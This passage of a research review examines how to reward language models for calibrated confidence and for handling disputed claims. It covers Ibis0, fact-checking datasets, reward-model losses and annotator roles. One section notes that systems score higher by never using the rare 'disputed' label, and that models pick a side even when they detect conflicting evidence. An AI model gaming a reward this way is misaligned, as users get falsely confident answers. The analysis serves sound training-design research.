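The questions cover drug effects on gene activity, genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Half the hypotheses in each field are true, and a model that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 32,000 questions from each field and called the result Ibis0. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score of the stated probability. One version reasoned before answering and another answered immediately. For a third version, they replaced the text output with a single probability and trained the model as a classifier with the log score.

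| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Ranking score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

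The untrained models could tell likelier hypotheses from less likely ones, but their probabilities were generally too low. The benchmark's even split between true and false hypotheses probably explains part of this. Only about 9% of measurements in the original drug data show a significant effect, so low probabilities would often be sensible outside the benchmark. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly. Rescaling their probabilities brought calibration close to Ibis0's but could not improve how they ranked the hypotheses.

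Igoe and colleagues also measured whether each new result changed a model's belief by the right amount. If a result moves a model from 50% to 80%, the model's odds have risen fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1. That change is the right size if the hypothesis's actual odds of being true are also four times higher after results like that one. A score of 1 means the changes are the right size, and lower scores mean overreaction. Qwen3 without reasoning scored 0.13, the immediate-answer Ibis0 scored 0.89, and the classifier scored 0.41 despite having the best Brier score.

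Classifiers trained on two fields kept only 26% to 70% of the full improvement in Brier score when tested on the third. They kept much of the gain in calibration, perhaps because every field had the same even split of true and false hypotheses, but almost none of the gain in telling the two apart.

The reported 2.5-fold gain in information comes from using Ibis0 to choose the next experiment. For each of 16 candidate experiments, a second trained model simulates possible results, and Ibis0 estimates how much each result would change its confidence. A search program then picks the experiment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits on average, about as much as moving from 50% to 73% confidence. Models that chose directly from a prompt gained at most 0.062 bits. Ibis0 did no better than other models when choosing directly, so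 the gain depends on the search.

The measure also favors the search, because Igoe and colleagues calculated information from the change in Ibis0's own beliefs, which is what the search is designed to maximize. When they measured how quickly belief moved towards the right answer, the search did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5.

### From a confidence level to a reward

*Med-R3* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training medical models to search for documents and reason about them, comes closest to putting an evidence grade into a reward. One stage of training rewards the model for retrieving stronger types of evidence. Another language model assigns each document a tier from 1 (strongest) to 6, and the document scores 7 minus its tier. But the model being trained gets no reward for stating how strong the evidence is, and its answers must still match a reference. *Evidence-Grounded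 AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes a model intended to judge its own uncertainty, but the training reward covers only format and accuracy.

| | IPCC levels | Ibis0 | Med-R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the label | A team of expert authors | The hidden experiment | A language model grades documents |
| Scale | Five levels, with likelihood separate | 0 or 1 | Six tiers |
| Threshold for "settled" | "Overwhelming" evidence, with no numerical cutoff | A statistical cutoff for each field | None |
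| Reward formula | None | 1 minus the squared gap | Average document score, plus points for other criteria |
| Disputed items | Authors describe evidence and agreement | No separate treatment | Questions without a unique answer removed |
| Revision of labels | Later reports | None | None |

A developer who wanted to reward a model for matching IPCC confidence levels would need a formula suited to levels that have an order but no numerical values. Using the Brier score would mean turning "medium confidence" into a probability, against the panel's guidance. The ranked probability score avoids this by having the model give a probability for each level. A lower score would bring a larger reward, although the formula still treats every step between levels as equal.

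Models also have few examples of weak claims to learn from. Only 13 of the 770 claims in Koneru and colleagues' dataset are labeled low confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, so published findings are a poor sample of the claims people ask about. A model trained on them could learn to answer "high" by default.

Labels also go out of date. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, the IPCC proposed publishing its next three main reports in 2028. That is about six years after the last set, and until then a model that correctly responded to a decisive new study could lose reward for departing from the old confidence level. Strong evidence can also turn out to be misleading. Tayebi Arasteh's dataset includes 395 once-standard medical practices that randomized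 trials later overturned.

Most questions have no expert panel, which is the biggest obstacle. Tayebi Arasteh got only 346 graded claims from two US expert panels on preventive care and public health. Published reviews that use GRADE could supply many more, but only on the medical questions they cover. For other claims, a developer could have a model assign the levels, as Lu and colleagues did for documents, but would still need expert judgments to check them. Fact-checking datasets such as CLIMATE-FEVER cover more everyday claims by using much simpler labels.

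## The "disputed" label in fact-checking datasets

Researchers build fact-checking datasets to train and test programs that judge claims against evidence. Each entry contains a claim, some evidence and a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". A few datasets add a fourth verdict for claims with evidence on both sides, which is the closest thing to a "disputed" category already in use. However, their designers meant this label for testing fact-checking programs, not for deciding which questions should earn a right-or-wrong reward.

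### Two definitions

For *CLIMATE-FEVER*, Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) used Google searches to collect claims about climate change, taking equal numbers from scientifically informed and skeptical sources. Climate scientists selected 1,535 checkable claims. For each claim, a program retrieved five sentences from Wikipedia, and annotators marked each sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or giving too little information. Each sentence received the majority label, or "too little information" if the annotators tied.

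A claim is disputed if the five sentences include "both supporting and refuting evidence", and one sentence on each side is enough. The label therefore records disagreement between sentences, not between people. If a sentence has two annotators and they disagree on whether it supports or refutes the claim, it counts for neither side.

The AVeriTeC dataset (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) has a broader fourth class, for claims that are "misleading due to conflicting evidence/cherry-picking, but not explicitly refuted". This includes accurate claims that leave out important context. In the guidelines' example, "Alice has never lost an election" is true, but Alice has only ever run unopposed. The dataset's 4,568 claims come from the articles of 50 fact-checking organizations and include every claim that the fact-checkers had rated true and a random selection of the others.

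Annotators use their judgment to assign this label. One annotator reads the fact-checkers' article, breaks its reasoning into questions, answers them from web sources and gives a verdict. A second annotator sees only the questions and answers and gives a separate verdict. If the verdicts differ, new annotators repeat both steps, and the researchers drop the claim if the verdicts differ again.

### One claim under both sets of rules

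CLIMATE-FEVER includes the claim "Droughts and floods have not changed since we've been using fossil fuels". Annotators marked one of its five evidence sentences as supporting the claim because it mentions research that found little change in drought over the past 60 years. They marked three others as refuting it, including one about climate change bringing more frequent droughts to a rainforest, so the claim is labelled disputed.

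Under AVeriTeC's guidelines, an annotator would split the claim in two, because droughts and floods are separate. The part about droughts covers a long period, and such a claim counts as refuted if the evidence contradicts it at any point in that period. The guidelines' example is "Poland has had no terror attacks", which was true before 2015 but not afterwards. The likely label is "refuted", although an annotator who saw the findings on drought as conflicting answers to the same question could choose the conflicting class.

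By contrast, CLIMATE-FEVER's rule would label the claim that Alice never lost as "supported", because a sentence saying that she ran unopposed doesn't contradict it. AVeriTeC puts the claim in the conflicting class.

CLIMATE-FEVER's rule also depends on how much evidence the program retrieves. Suppose 90% of the relevant sentences support a claim and 10% refute it. A random sample of five sentences will include at least one that refutes the claim 41% of the time, and a sample of twenty will 88% of the time. Retrieving more sentences could therefore change a claim's label from supported to disputed even if the balance of evidence stays the same. A rule based on the share of sentences on each side would not have this problem.

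### Class size and annotator agreement

The disputed class contains 153 of CLIMATE-FEVER's 1,535 claims, or 10%. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) counts 154 out of 808, but that total appears to cover only supported and disputed claims. The paper also counts conflicts in HealthVer, a dataset that pairs health claims with sentences from coronavirus research abstracts. In HealthVer, 477 of 1,084 claims had evidence on both sides, though many of the 477 were near-duplicates and they covered only 55 topics. The share may be higher because individual studies contradict each other more often than the Wikipedia sentences in CLIMATE-FEVER do.

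In AVeriTeC, the conflicting class makes up 6.3% to 7.6% of claims across the training, development and test sets.

Annotators often disagreed about how to label the sentences in CLIMATE-FEVER. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.334 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.52 across ten batches. Annotation errors are especially likely to change the label of a disputed claim. If a disputed claim has only one refuting sentence and an annotator wrongly marks it as neutral, the claim is no longer disputed, whereas a claim with four supporting sentences is still "supported" after the same mistake.

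A second group of annotators repeated the work on 100 AVeriTeC claims. Chance-corrected agreement on the verdict was 0.619, which with four labels means the two groups gave the same verdict about 71% of the time. Xu (2026) points out in *Cherry-pick Override* that this figure covers all the labels together. A sample of 100 would normally contain only six or seven conflicting claims, too few to show how reliably annotators recognize them. Xu started an independent check of the labels but did not complete it.

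AVeriTeC's procedure for dropping claims may also remove some of the most disputed ones, since repeated disagreement between annotators can be a sign that the evidence really is divided.

The table shows how the two datasets compare on the six points of a full specification.

| | CLIMATE-FEVER | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the label | Annotators judge sentences, and a rule combines their verdicts | Two annotators who must agree |
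| Scale | Four labels | Four labels |
| Threshold for "settled" | Evidence on one side only | Annotators' judgment |
| Reward formula | None | None |
| Disputed items | A separate label | A separate label, shared with misleading claims |
| Revision of labels | None | None |

AVeriTeC's annotators also had to use evidence published before the claim, so that a system could not benefit from hindsight. A training label would need to take later evidence into account, because a new study might settle the question.

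### How well systems recognize the class

Researchers usually measure performance on each class with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. For the "conflicting" class, the score combines the share of a system's "conflicting" verdicts that are right with the share of conflicting claims that the system finds. The table gives F1 scores on AVeriTeC for four early systems. The rows come from different test runs, so comparing classes is more informative than comparing systems.

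| System | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline, given the annotators' evidence | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Original baseline, with its own search | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5, without search | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Team Papelo's four-label version, 2024 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The original baseline used essentially the same rule as CLIMATE-FEVER. A classifier judged each piece of evidence separately, and the program labeled a claim conflicting if some pieces supported it and others refuted it. Even with the annotators' own evidence, only about 10% of the claims it labeled conflicting belonged in that class. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that the classifier often wrongly labeled background information as a refutation.

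AVeriTeC became the basis of an annual competition, which 21 teams entered in 2024. The winner scored 63%, but most of the top systems did much worse on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence than on the rest, according to the organizers' report, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024).

Some teams scored higher by never using the "disputed" label. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) reports that Team Papelo's system chose the right label for 41.5% of claims when all four were available, while versions that could answer only "supported" or "refuted" were right 70.5% to 72.0% of the time. The two missing labels applied to 14.6% of the development claims, so leaving them out sacrificed little accuracy. A binary truth reward on these labels would create the same incentive to avoid the two less common ones.

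Another team tried training a separate detector for conflicting claims. According to *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), the detector failed because less than 7% of the training examples were labeled as conflicting.

The 2025 competition allowed only open models, which had to check each claim in under a minute. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes a new method for scoring the evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports a winning score of 0.33 and a second-place score of 0.27. These scores are not comparable with the previous year's 63%, and the leaderboard does not break them down by class.

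*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including two leading systems from the 2025 competition. On CLIMATE-FEVER, the best overall accuracy was 45%, and a small model that read the claim without any evidence reached 44%. Every system's average F1 score across the labels was well below its accuracy. The researchers link this gap to the uneven mix of labels, in which "supported" dominates and "conflicting" is rare.

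Language models do better when they receive the evidence and a clear explanation of the label. Xu gave models the annotators' evidence for 150 of AVeriTeC's conflicting claims. The prompt described the conflicting label in detail, told the models not to pick a side on such claims, and included three examples. By majority vote, a panel of three models chose "conflicting" for 77% of the claims and picked a side on 18.7%. Four newer models, tested individually, picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0%.

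One of the claims was "face masks cause hypoxia" (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a warning about people with lung disease wearing N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

The models had often detected the conflict. When Xu asked them in a new conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided, two of them answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, and for fewer than 12% of the claims on which picking a side was correct. Xu suggests, but did not test, that the incentive to guess described by Kalai and colleagues may explain why the models pick a side even when they detect the conflict.

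### Four kinds of conflict in one class

Evidence can conflict for several reasons, and only some of them mean the question has no right answer. The table shows the label each set of rules would probably give if the evidence included both sides.

| Source of the conflict | Example | CLIMATE-FEVER's rule | AVeriTeC's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good studies disagree | "A daily glass of wine protects the heart" | Disputed | Conflicting |
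| The claim is accurate but misleading | "Alice has never lost an election" | Supported | Conflicting |
| One part is true and another false | "Productivity rose in Scotland and in Wales", when it rose only in Scotland | Disputed | Split into one supported and one refuted claim |
| Good and bad sources disagree | "Paul Pogba quit the French football team over President Macron's comments on terrorism" | Disputed | Refuted |

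Some claims have parts too closely connected to split. AVeriTeC's guidelines cover cases where one part of such a claim lacks evidence, but not cases where one part is supported and the other refuted.

Of these examples, only the wine claim clearly belongs in a class that gets no right-or-wrong reward. The facts about Alice are settled, and a verifier could check whether a response mentions that she ran unopposed. The productivity claim contains two factual questions, each with its own answer. If a developer sent all of these to preference judgment, the model would lose a usable training signal, and raters might reward a response for sounding balanced about a false claim.

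The Pogba claim also shows how someone could abuse the "disputed" label. If the program searched the whole web, a single unreliable website could be enough to get a settled claim labeled disputed under CLIMATE-FEVER's rule. Diggelmann and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using only Wikipedia.

A developer could deal with the mixture by recording the reason for each conflict along with the label. AVeriTeC already contains some of this information, because its annotators write a short justification for every verdict and, when evidence conflicts, explain which answers contradict each other.

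### CONFACT and conflicts over settled claims

Later researchers have often left out the disputed class. Diggelmann and colleagues excluded it from their own baseline test to match the method of an earlier dataset, and *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) followed them, testing on the remaining 1,381 claims.

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, dropped the "disputed" label for a different reason. They wanted to know whether models could find the right answer when sources disagree, so they needed claims that had a right answer. Their dataset, CONFACT, began with 3,180 claims from AVeriTeC and another collection, all of which fact-checkers had clearly judged true or false. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, searched Google for it and kept the top ten pages. GPT-4 then judged which side each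 page took.

It found pages on both sides for 611 claims (19%), and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 (9% of the original claims). All 287 already had a clear verdict, so this is a useful measure of how CLIMATE-FEVER's rule would perform on the open web. If the rate were similar across AVeriTeC, the rule would mislabel about as many settled claims as the conflicting class contains.

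Ge and colleagues then tested three open models on the questions. The correct answer was "no" for 82% of the 287 confirmed conflicts, so accuracy was a poor measure. When a model answered from each paragraph separately and took a majority vote, it was right 82.9% of the time, but only because it almost always said "no". The researchers therefore also reported the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

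Telling the models how reliable each source was gave only a small improvement. The best method with this information had an average F1 score between 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points higher than the best method without it. Removing unreliable sources before the model saw them made almost no difference when the ratings came from expert reviewers. People also found the task hard. Four language-processing researchers judged a sample of 20 claims and were right only about half the time, with or without source information, partly because they often answered "unsure".

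The disputed class would be hard to fix by filtering out bad sources, because a developer would need to recognize when a conflict comes from an unreliable page. Neither the models nor the people in these tests were good at this.

### NATCONFQA and questions with conflicting answers

Nachshoni and colleagues kept the disputed claims but replaced the single label with more detailed annotations. They took 188 claims with evidence on both sides from CLIMATE-FEVER and HealthVer and retrieved the full passages containing the evidence. Annotators first checked that the evidence conflicted, then wrote an open question about the subject, listed the answers found in the passages, and marked which pairs of answers could not both be true.

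For example, the passages might give both 0.45°C and 0.8°C as the warming caused by greenhouse gases. A good response reports both figures and makes clear that they conflict. If the question is which pets can test positive for the coronavirus, "dogs", "cats" and "ferrets" are all correct, and a response should simply list them.

The resulting dataset, NATCONFQA, has 408 questions without conflicting answers and 269 with them, of which 180 are yes-or-no questions and 89 are open. Since annotators were supposed to write an open question for every real conflict, they probably found no usable conflict in about half of the 188 claims. An independent reviewer checked 40 entries and agreed with 93% of the answers and 92% of the conflicting pairs. These figures measure how often one person accepted existing labels, which is easier to achieve than agreement between people working separately.

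The researchers tested eight leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With an ordinary prompt, the models reported between 37.8% (GPT-4o) and 67.8% (o3) of the conflicts. Telling them in the prompt to look for conflicts raised the share by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points. The table shows the average across the eight models.

| Type of question | Conflicts reported, ordinary prompt | Conflicts reported, told to look for them |
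|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 54.5% | 71.3% |
| Open, all answers conflict | 53.1% | 72.9% |
| Open, only some answers conflict | 46.0% | 53.3% |

The instruction helped least when only some of the answers conflicted, which is probably the most common situation in real research. It also slightly lowered answer quality on questions without any conflict, by up to 5.5 points in the four models tested.

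A person then read 160 responses that four of the models, given the ordinary prompt, wrote to the questions with conflicting answers, and found errors in half of them. In 42% of the faulty responses, the model gave one answer and left out the others. In 17% it combined the answers into a vaguer one, for instance by averaging two numbers, and in 13% it invented information that removed the conflict. Only 5% failed to answer the question. A verifier could not tell from a single "disputed" label which of these mistakes a response contained, but it could check for each one if it had a list of the answers and the conflicts between them.

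## Sending questions without one right answer to preference judgment

A developer who stops using the verifier for a disputed question needs another way to reward the model's responses. The usual choice is preference judgment, often through a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

Most datasets record one person's choice per pair. The standard loss for training a reward model on a pair is

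loss = −log σ(chosen − rejected)

where "chosen" and "rejected" are the reward model's scores for the two responses, and σ turns the gap between them into a number from 0 to 1. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If 55 people in 100 would choose response A, and the one person who saw the pair was among them, the pair pushes A's score upwards just as hard as if all 100 agreed. Opposing choices on similar pairs partly cancel out, but nothing in a single pair shows how contested it was.

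### Reward models on prompts with several good answers

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested whether this causes problems when people disagree. They sorted prompts by whether they have a single correct answer or allow several. Separately, they sorted pairs of responses by whether people can tell them apart or they are paraphrases.

The test set had 150 pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators sorted the pairs by majority vote. Each annotator also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the average of these estimates was the study's measure of "human preference".

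The table shows how closely the scores of a popular open reward model correlated with those estimates. The last column is for a version trained with a modified loss.

| Pairs | Standard loss | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single correct answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Several correct answers | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Several correct answers, familiar datasets | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Several correct answers, unfamiliar datasets | 0.25 | 0.38 |
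| Responses clearly different | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Responses paraphrase each other | 0.63 | 0.65 |

With the standard loss, the reward model's estimate of the share preferring a response was off by an average of 26 percentage points when a prompt had several correct answers and 16 when it had one. The difference in correlation between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Paraphrases made almost no difference, although the researchers had expected them to.

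The gains from the modified loss are less certain. The largest gain, on unfamiliar datasets, comes from only 34 pairs. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.54. The published group sizes are also inconsistent, because 106 pairs have several correct answers but the familiar and unfamiliar subsets contain 66 and 34, a total of 100.

### A margin for disagreement

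The modified loss subtracts a margin, m, from the gap between the scores:

loss = −log σ(chosen − rejected − m)

m = |votes for A − n/2| ÷ (n/2)

n is the number of votes on the pair. Padmakumar and colleagues could not afford to collect more human votes, so they asked Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, to judge each pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6 and a 5–5 vote gives 0.

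The margin makes the reward model learn bigger gaps for clear choices. If the chosen response already scores 1 point higher, a unanimous pair still widens the gap with a strength of 0.5, and an evenly split pair with a strength of 0.27. The evenly split pair gets the standard loss, so training keeps raising the score of the response that one annotator happened to choose, with no limit. The margin therefore strengthens what the model learns from clear pairs but doesn't stop it from learning a false preference from contested ones.

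The formula also gives the same margin whichever response the votes favor. If all ten simulated votes go to the response the human annotator rejected, the margin is 1, and training pushes harder towards the annotator's choice.

A developer could avoid both problems by using the vote share as a graded label. For a 55–45 split, the loss would be lowest when the scores differ by about 0.2 and would rise with a larger gap. Padmakumar and colleagues compared the margin only with the standard loss. They present the margin as an easy patch and acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can imitate the variety of human preferences.

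It is also unclear which of their two categories disputed facts belong in. Unlike a request for a poem, which has many good answers, the question of whether seed oils (such as sunflower or soybean oil) cause inflammation has one true answer for a given oil, dose and group of people. But the evidence may not be enough to establish that answer, so an annotator could reasonably put the question in either category.

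### A rubric for each category

A developer can instead write separate instructions for each kind of prompt. Patel (2025) proposed such a scheme in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*. GRAPE stands for Generalized Relative Advantage Policy Evolution.

The developer groups prompts into categories such as coding, mathematics and safety, then writes a rubric for each category and assigns each item a weight. If an item has a known answer, a judge model compares the response with it. Otherwise, the judge model follows written instructions for critiquing that aspect of the response. Patel recommends breaking vague items into smaller ones that a program or judge can check. For example, "handles unusual inputs" might become "does not crash when the input is empty". For each item, the judge model outputs its reasoning, a score from 0 to 1 and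 its confidence in the score.

The reward adds up the item scores:

reward = k × sum of (weight × score × average confidence) ÷ sum of average confidences

Here k is the number of items, and an item's average confidence comes from all the responses in its category. Patel includes it because low confidence usually points to a badly written item.

On disputed questions, a judge's confidence may be low because the evidence is hard to judge. Suppose a rubric gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and clear writing 0.3. If the judge's average confidence is 0.4 for accuracy and 0.9 for writing, the formula changes the effective weights to about 0.43 and 0.42, and accuracy loses most of its priority over writing.

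Patel presents GRAPE as a set of ideas for others to investigate and reports no test of it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports results for a related method, which trains a model using a rubric for each prompt instead of each category, an overall quality score, and programs that check explicit instructions. The roughly 13,000 prompts covered instruction-following, creative and other open-ended writing, and advice on decisions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, using all three rewards together gave better and steadier results than using the rubric or the overall score alone. This is little evidence of how well the method would handle contested facts.

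### Who sorts the prompts

All these schemes need someone to decide which prompts go to a verifier. Developers have published little about how they do this, and almost nothing about how often they get it wrong.

For *Olmo 3*, a prompt's source largely determined its reward. One set of college exam questions came with expert answers. For prompts from an older training set, Tülu 3, the developers had GPT-4.1 extract a reference answer from the existing response. If one of those prompts concerned a disputed claim, the old response would become the standard for judging new ones, whichever side it took.

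*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company MiniMax, divides 25,000 general prompts by whether they have a ground-truth answer. For prompts that do, a judge model grades how well the response matches that answer. For the rest, the judge compares the response with a reference response and scores it −1 if it is worse, 0 if similar and 1 if better. An internal tagging system helps select the prompts without a ground-truth answer. The developers checked their judge against human ratings but give no error rate for sorting the prompts. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) makes a similar division, with a judge model choosing between "preferred", "tie" and "dispreferred" on subjective tasks.

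*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from another Chinese developer, separates tasks that are easy to verify from those that are hard to verify, but doesn't explain who decides which are which. For the hard-to-verify tasks, the model in training scores its own answers against a rubric. The developers say this needs few human annotations. On a disputed question, however, the judge would start with the same beliefs as the model it was scoring.

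Of these developers, only Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) give an error rate, in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*. They trained a small classifier to find finance questions whose answers a short program can check, such as calculations and multiple-choice questions. In validation, 98% of the questions it selected were suitable, and it found 92% of the suitable ones.

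Those figures imply a test set with about equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable questions. In a pool with fewer suitable ones, a larger share of the classifier's selections would be mistakes. If 100 questions in 1,000 were suitable, the classifier would select about 92 of them and 17 unsuitable ones, so about 16% of its selections would be mistakes. Hayrapetyan and colleagues say language models labeled the training data for their two other classifiers, but they don't say who labeled the data for this one.

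Even a perfect classifier of this type would miss many disputed questions, because it sorts by the form of the answer. "Do seed oils cause inflammation? (A) Yes (B) No" has an answer that a program can compare with a key, so it would probably go to the verifier. The other developers also sort prompts by whether an answer exists or is easy to check. None of them describes a step for checking whether experts accept the answer.

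The table compares three of the schemes on the six points of a full specification.

| | Margin (Padmakumar and colleagues) | GRAPE (Patel) | *MiniMax-M1*, prompts without ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the label | One annotator, with ten votes from a model | A judge model with a rubric | A judge model |
| Scale | A choice between two responses, with a margin from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 for each item | −1, 0 or 1 |
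| Threshold for "settled" | None | None | Whether a ground-truth answer exists |
| Reward formula | The score from a reward model trained with the margin | Weighted sum of item scores | Result of the comparison |
| Disputed items | A smaller margin | No separate treatment | No separate treatment |
| Revision of labels | None | Developers can update rubrics | Developers recalibrate the judge if it starts to favor long responses |

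### Three roles for the people who judge

Even with perfect sorting, a developer has to decide whose preferences should count, and why. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators.

In extension, the first of these, annotators stand in for the developer and try to judge as its staff would. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. A developer can overrule these annotators whenever it disagrees.

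In the second role, annotators supply evidence, either about a fact, which calls for expertise, or about what a community thinks, which calls for a representative sample. In the third role, annotators have authority. A representative group settles a question because its members have the standing to do so, much as a legislature does, and their decision binds the developer even if the developer disagrees.

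Each role would mean a different procedure for the seed oil question.

| Role | Who judges | A suitable question | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who think like the developer | "Which response best fits company policy?" | Someone misread the policy |
| Evidence about the fact | People who know the research | "Given what you know, is this response accurate?" | The evidence may be unclear, or some judges may be mistaken |
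| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample | "Would most people agree with this response?" | Public opinion is divided |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to give this response?" | The group needs a fair way to decide, such as a vote |

Coyne recommends the second role, evidence about the fact, for questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. He also suggests that a yes-or-no majority verdict may be enough for these questions, because a large group of fairly reliable judges is usually right. If 101 people judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. A bigger panel therefore makes a misconception more likely to win if most judges share it, and on a disputed question the developer may not know whether its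 judges are more likely to be right or wrong.

Politically charged facts can involve two roles at once. Coyne considers whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The result is a matter of fact, but he would have a representative group decide whether the model should give it. More generally, he advises developers to split a judgment into parts and choose suitable annotators for each. For the seed oil question, nutrition researchers could judge accuracy while the developer's own staff judge tone.

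If a developer asks only "Which response is better?", annotators have to guess their role. Some may pick the response they think is true, while others pick the one they think the company wants. Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

### Seed oils and the voting age

Suppose a user asks whether seed oils cause inflammation. Short trials have mostly found that linoleic acid, the main fat in many of these oils, does not raise blood markers of inflammation. Critics reply that the body can convert some linoleic acid into compounds that promote inflammation, and that short trials can't rule out effects over decades. A good response would report the trial results and explain how much doubt the critics' points leave.

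Suppose 100 members of the public choose between two responses to the question "Are seed oils harmful?", one saying "yes" and the other "no", and everyone chooses the answer they already believe. If 40 believe seed oils are harmful, "no" wins by 60 to 40. If a popular documentary then persuades another 30, "yes" wins by 70 to 30. The reward has reversed although nobody has published a new study. If the developer adds a response that describes the evidence accurately, the 70 believers may still prefer "yes".

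The size of the effect depends on how closely people's choices follow their beliefs. Some will prefer a careful response to one that agrees with them. But unless the instructions tell them to set their own views aside, they can reasonably choose the answer they think is true.

Whether 16-year-olds should vote is a different kind of question because it depends on values, such as how much maturity the right to vote requires. No future trial could show that one side was wrong. Coyne argues that evidence is the wrong role for such questions, and that extension or authority could be appropriate. A panel that represents the public should reflect changes in public opinion on the voting age, but a panel on seed oils should not change its verdict because of a documentary.

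Preference judgment is therefore a better fit for the question of whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote, but the developer still has to be careful about what it asks. If a panel of people chooses between an essay in favor and an essay against, the reward trains the model to side with the majority. It is easier to justify having the panel decide how the model should handle the question, for instance by giving both cases or declining to take a side. Even then, a panel of only adults would exclude the people whose vote is in question. A verifier can still check the factual parts, such as how many 16-year-olds turn out to vote in Austria, where they can vote in national elections.

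### Asking whether a response is fair

A developer could keep preference judgment for the seed oil question by asking people which response presents the evidence more fairly, instead of which one they prefer. Someone who believes that seed oils are harmful can still notice that a response leaves out the trials, and someone who thinks the fear is a myth can still notice that a response ignores the lack of long-term data. This method doesn't require a settled answer, and it gives an accurate account of the dispute a chance to beat a response that confidently takes one side.

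Coyne gives this idea some support by citing survey research showing that small changes in wording can substantially change people's answers. He also calls for experiments on how instructions affect annotators, so it is uncertain how well asking them to be fair would stop them from rewarding answers that match their own beliefs. Someone with strong views might try to be fair and still see an accurate summary as biased.

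Judges' lack of knowledge is a bigger problem. Suppose that 18 of 20 good studies support one conclusion, and a response describes two studies on each side. The response will look fair to anyone who doesn't know about the other 16. Specialists could spot the omission, but their time is expensive. Judge models are cheaper, but the models Polzak and colleagues tested were not skeptical enough of weak studies, even when given the studies.

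For prompts without a checkable answer, *Step 3.5 Flash* gives zero reward to responses that contain fabricated citations or overconfident claims, which covers part of what fairness requires. To apply this rule to questions about seed oils, the judge would need to know how much confidence the evidence justifies.

Specialists could write a short summary of the research, which the developer would give to every judge, human or model. The judges could then use a rubric to check whether the response reports the short trials, mentions the lack of long ones and avoids claiming certainty. A person who knows nothing about nutrition could do this, and so could a verifier. The specialists would have to agree only on what the studies found, which is easier than agreeing on whether seed oils are harmful.

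## Agreement thresholds in Community Notes and in voting among model answers

Sources can meet an agreement threshold and still all be wrong, for instance when specialists approve the same summary of the research because they all relied on one flawed review. A developer can learn more from agreement when the sources reached their answers separately.

Suppose three sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If they work independently, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. They therefore agree on 52% of questions, and when they agree they are right 98% of the time. If they copy one another, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time.

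| How the sources answer | All three agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 52% | 98% |
| Copying on half the questions | 76% | 86% |
| Always copying | 100% | 80% |

Copying lets more claims pass the threshold, so a developer who only counted the claims settled would mistake it for an improvement.

### How Community Notes scores a note

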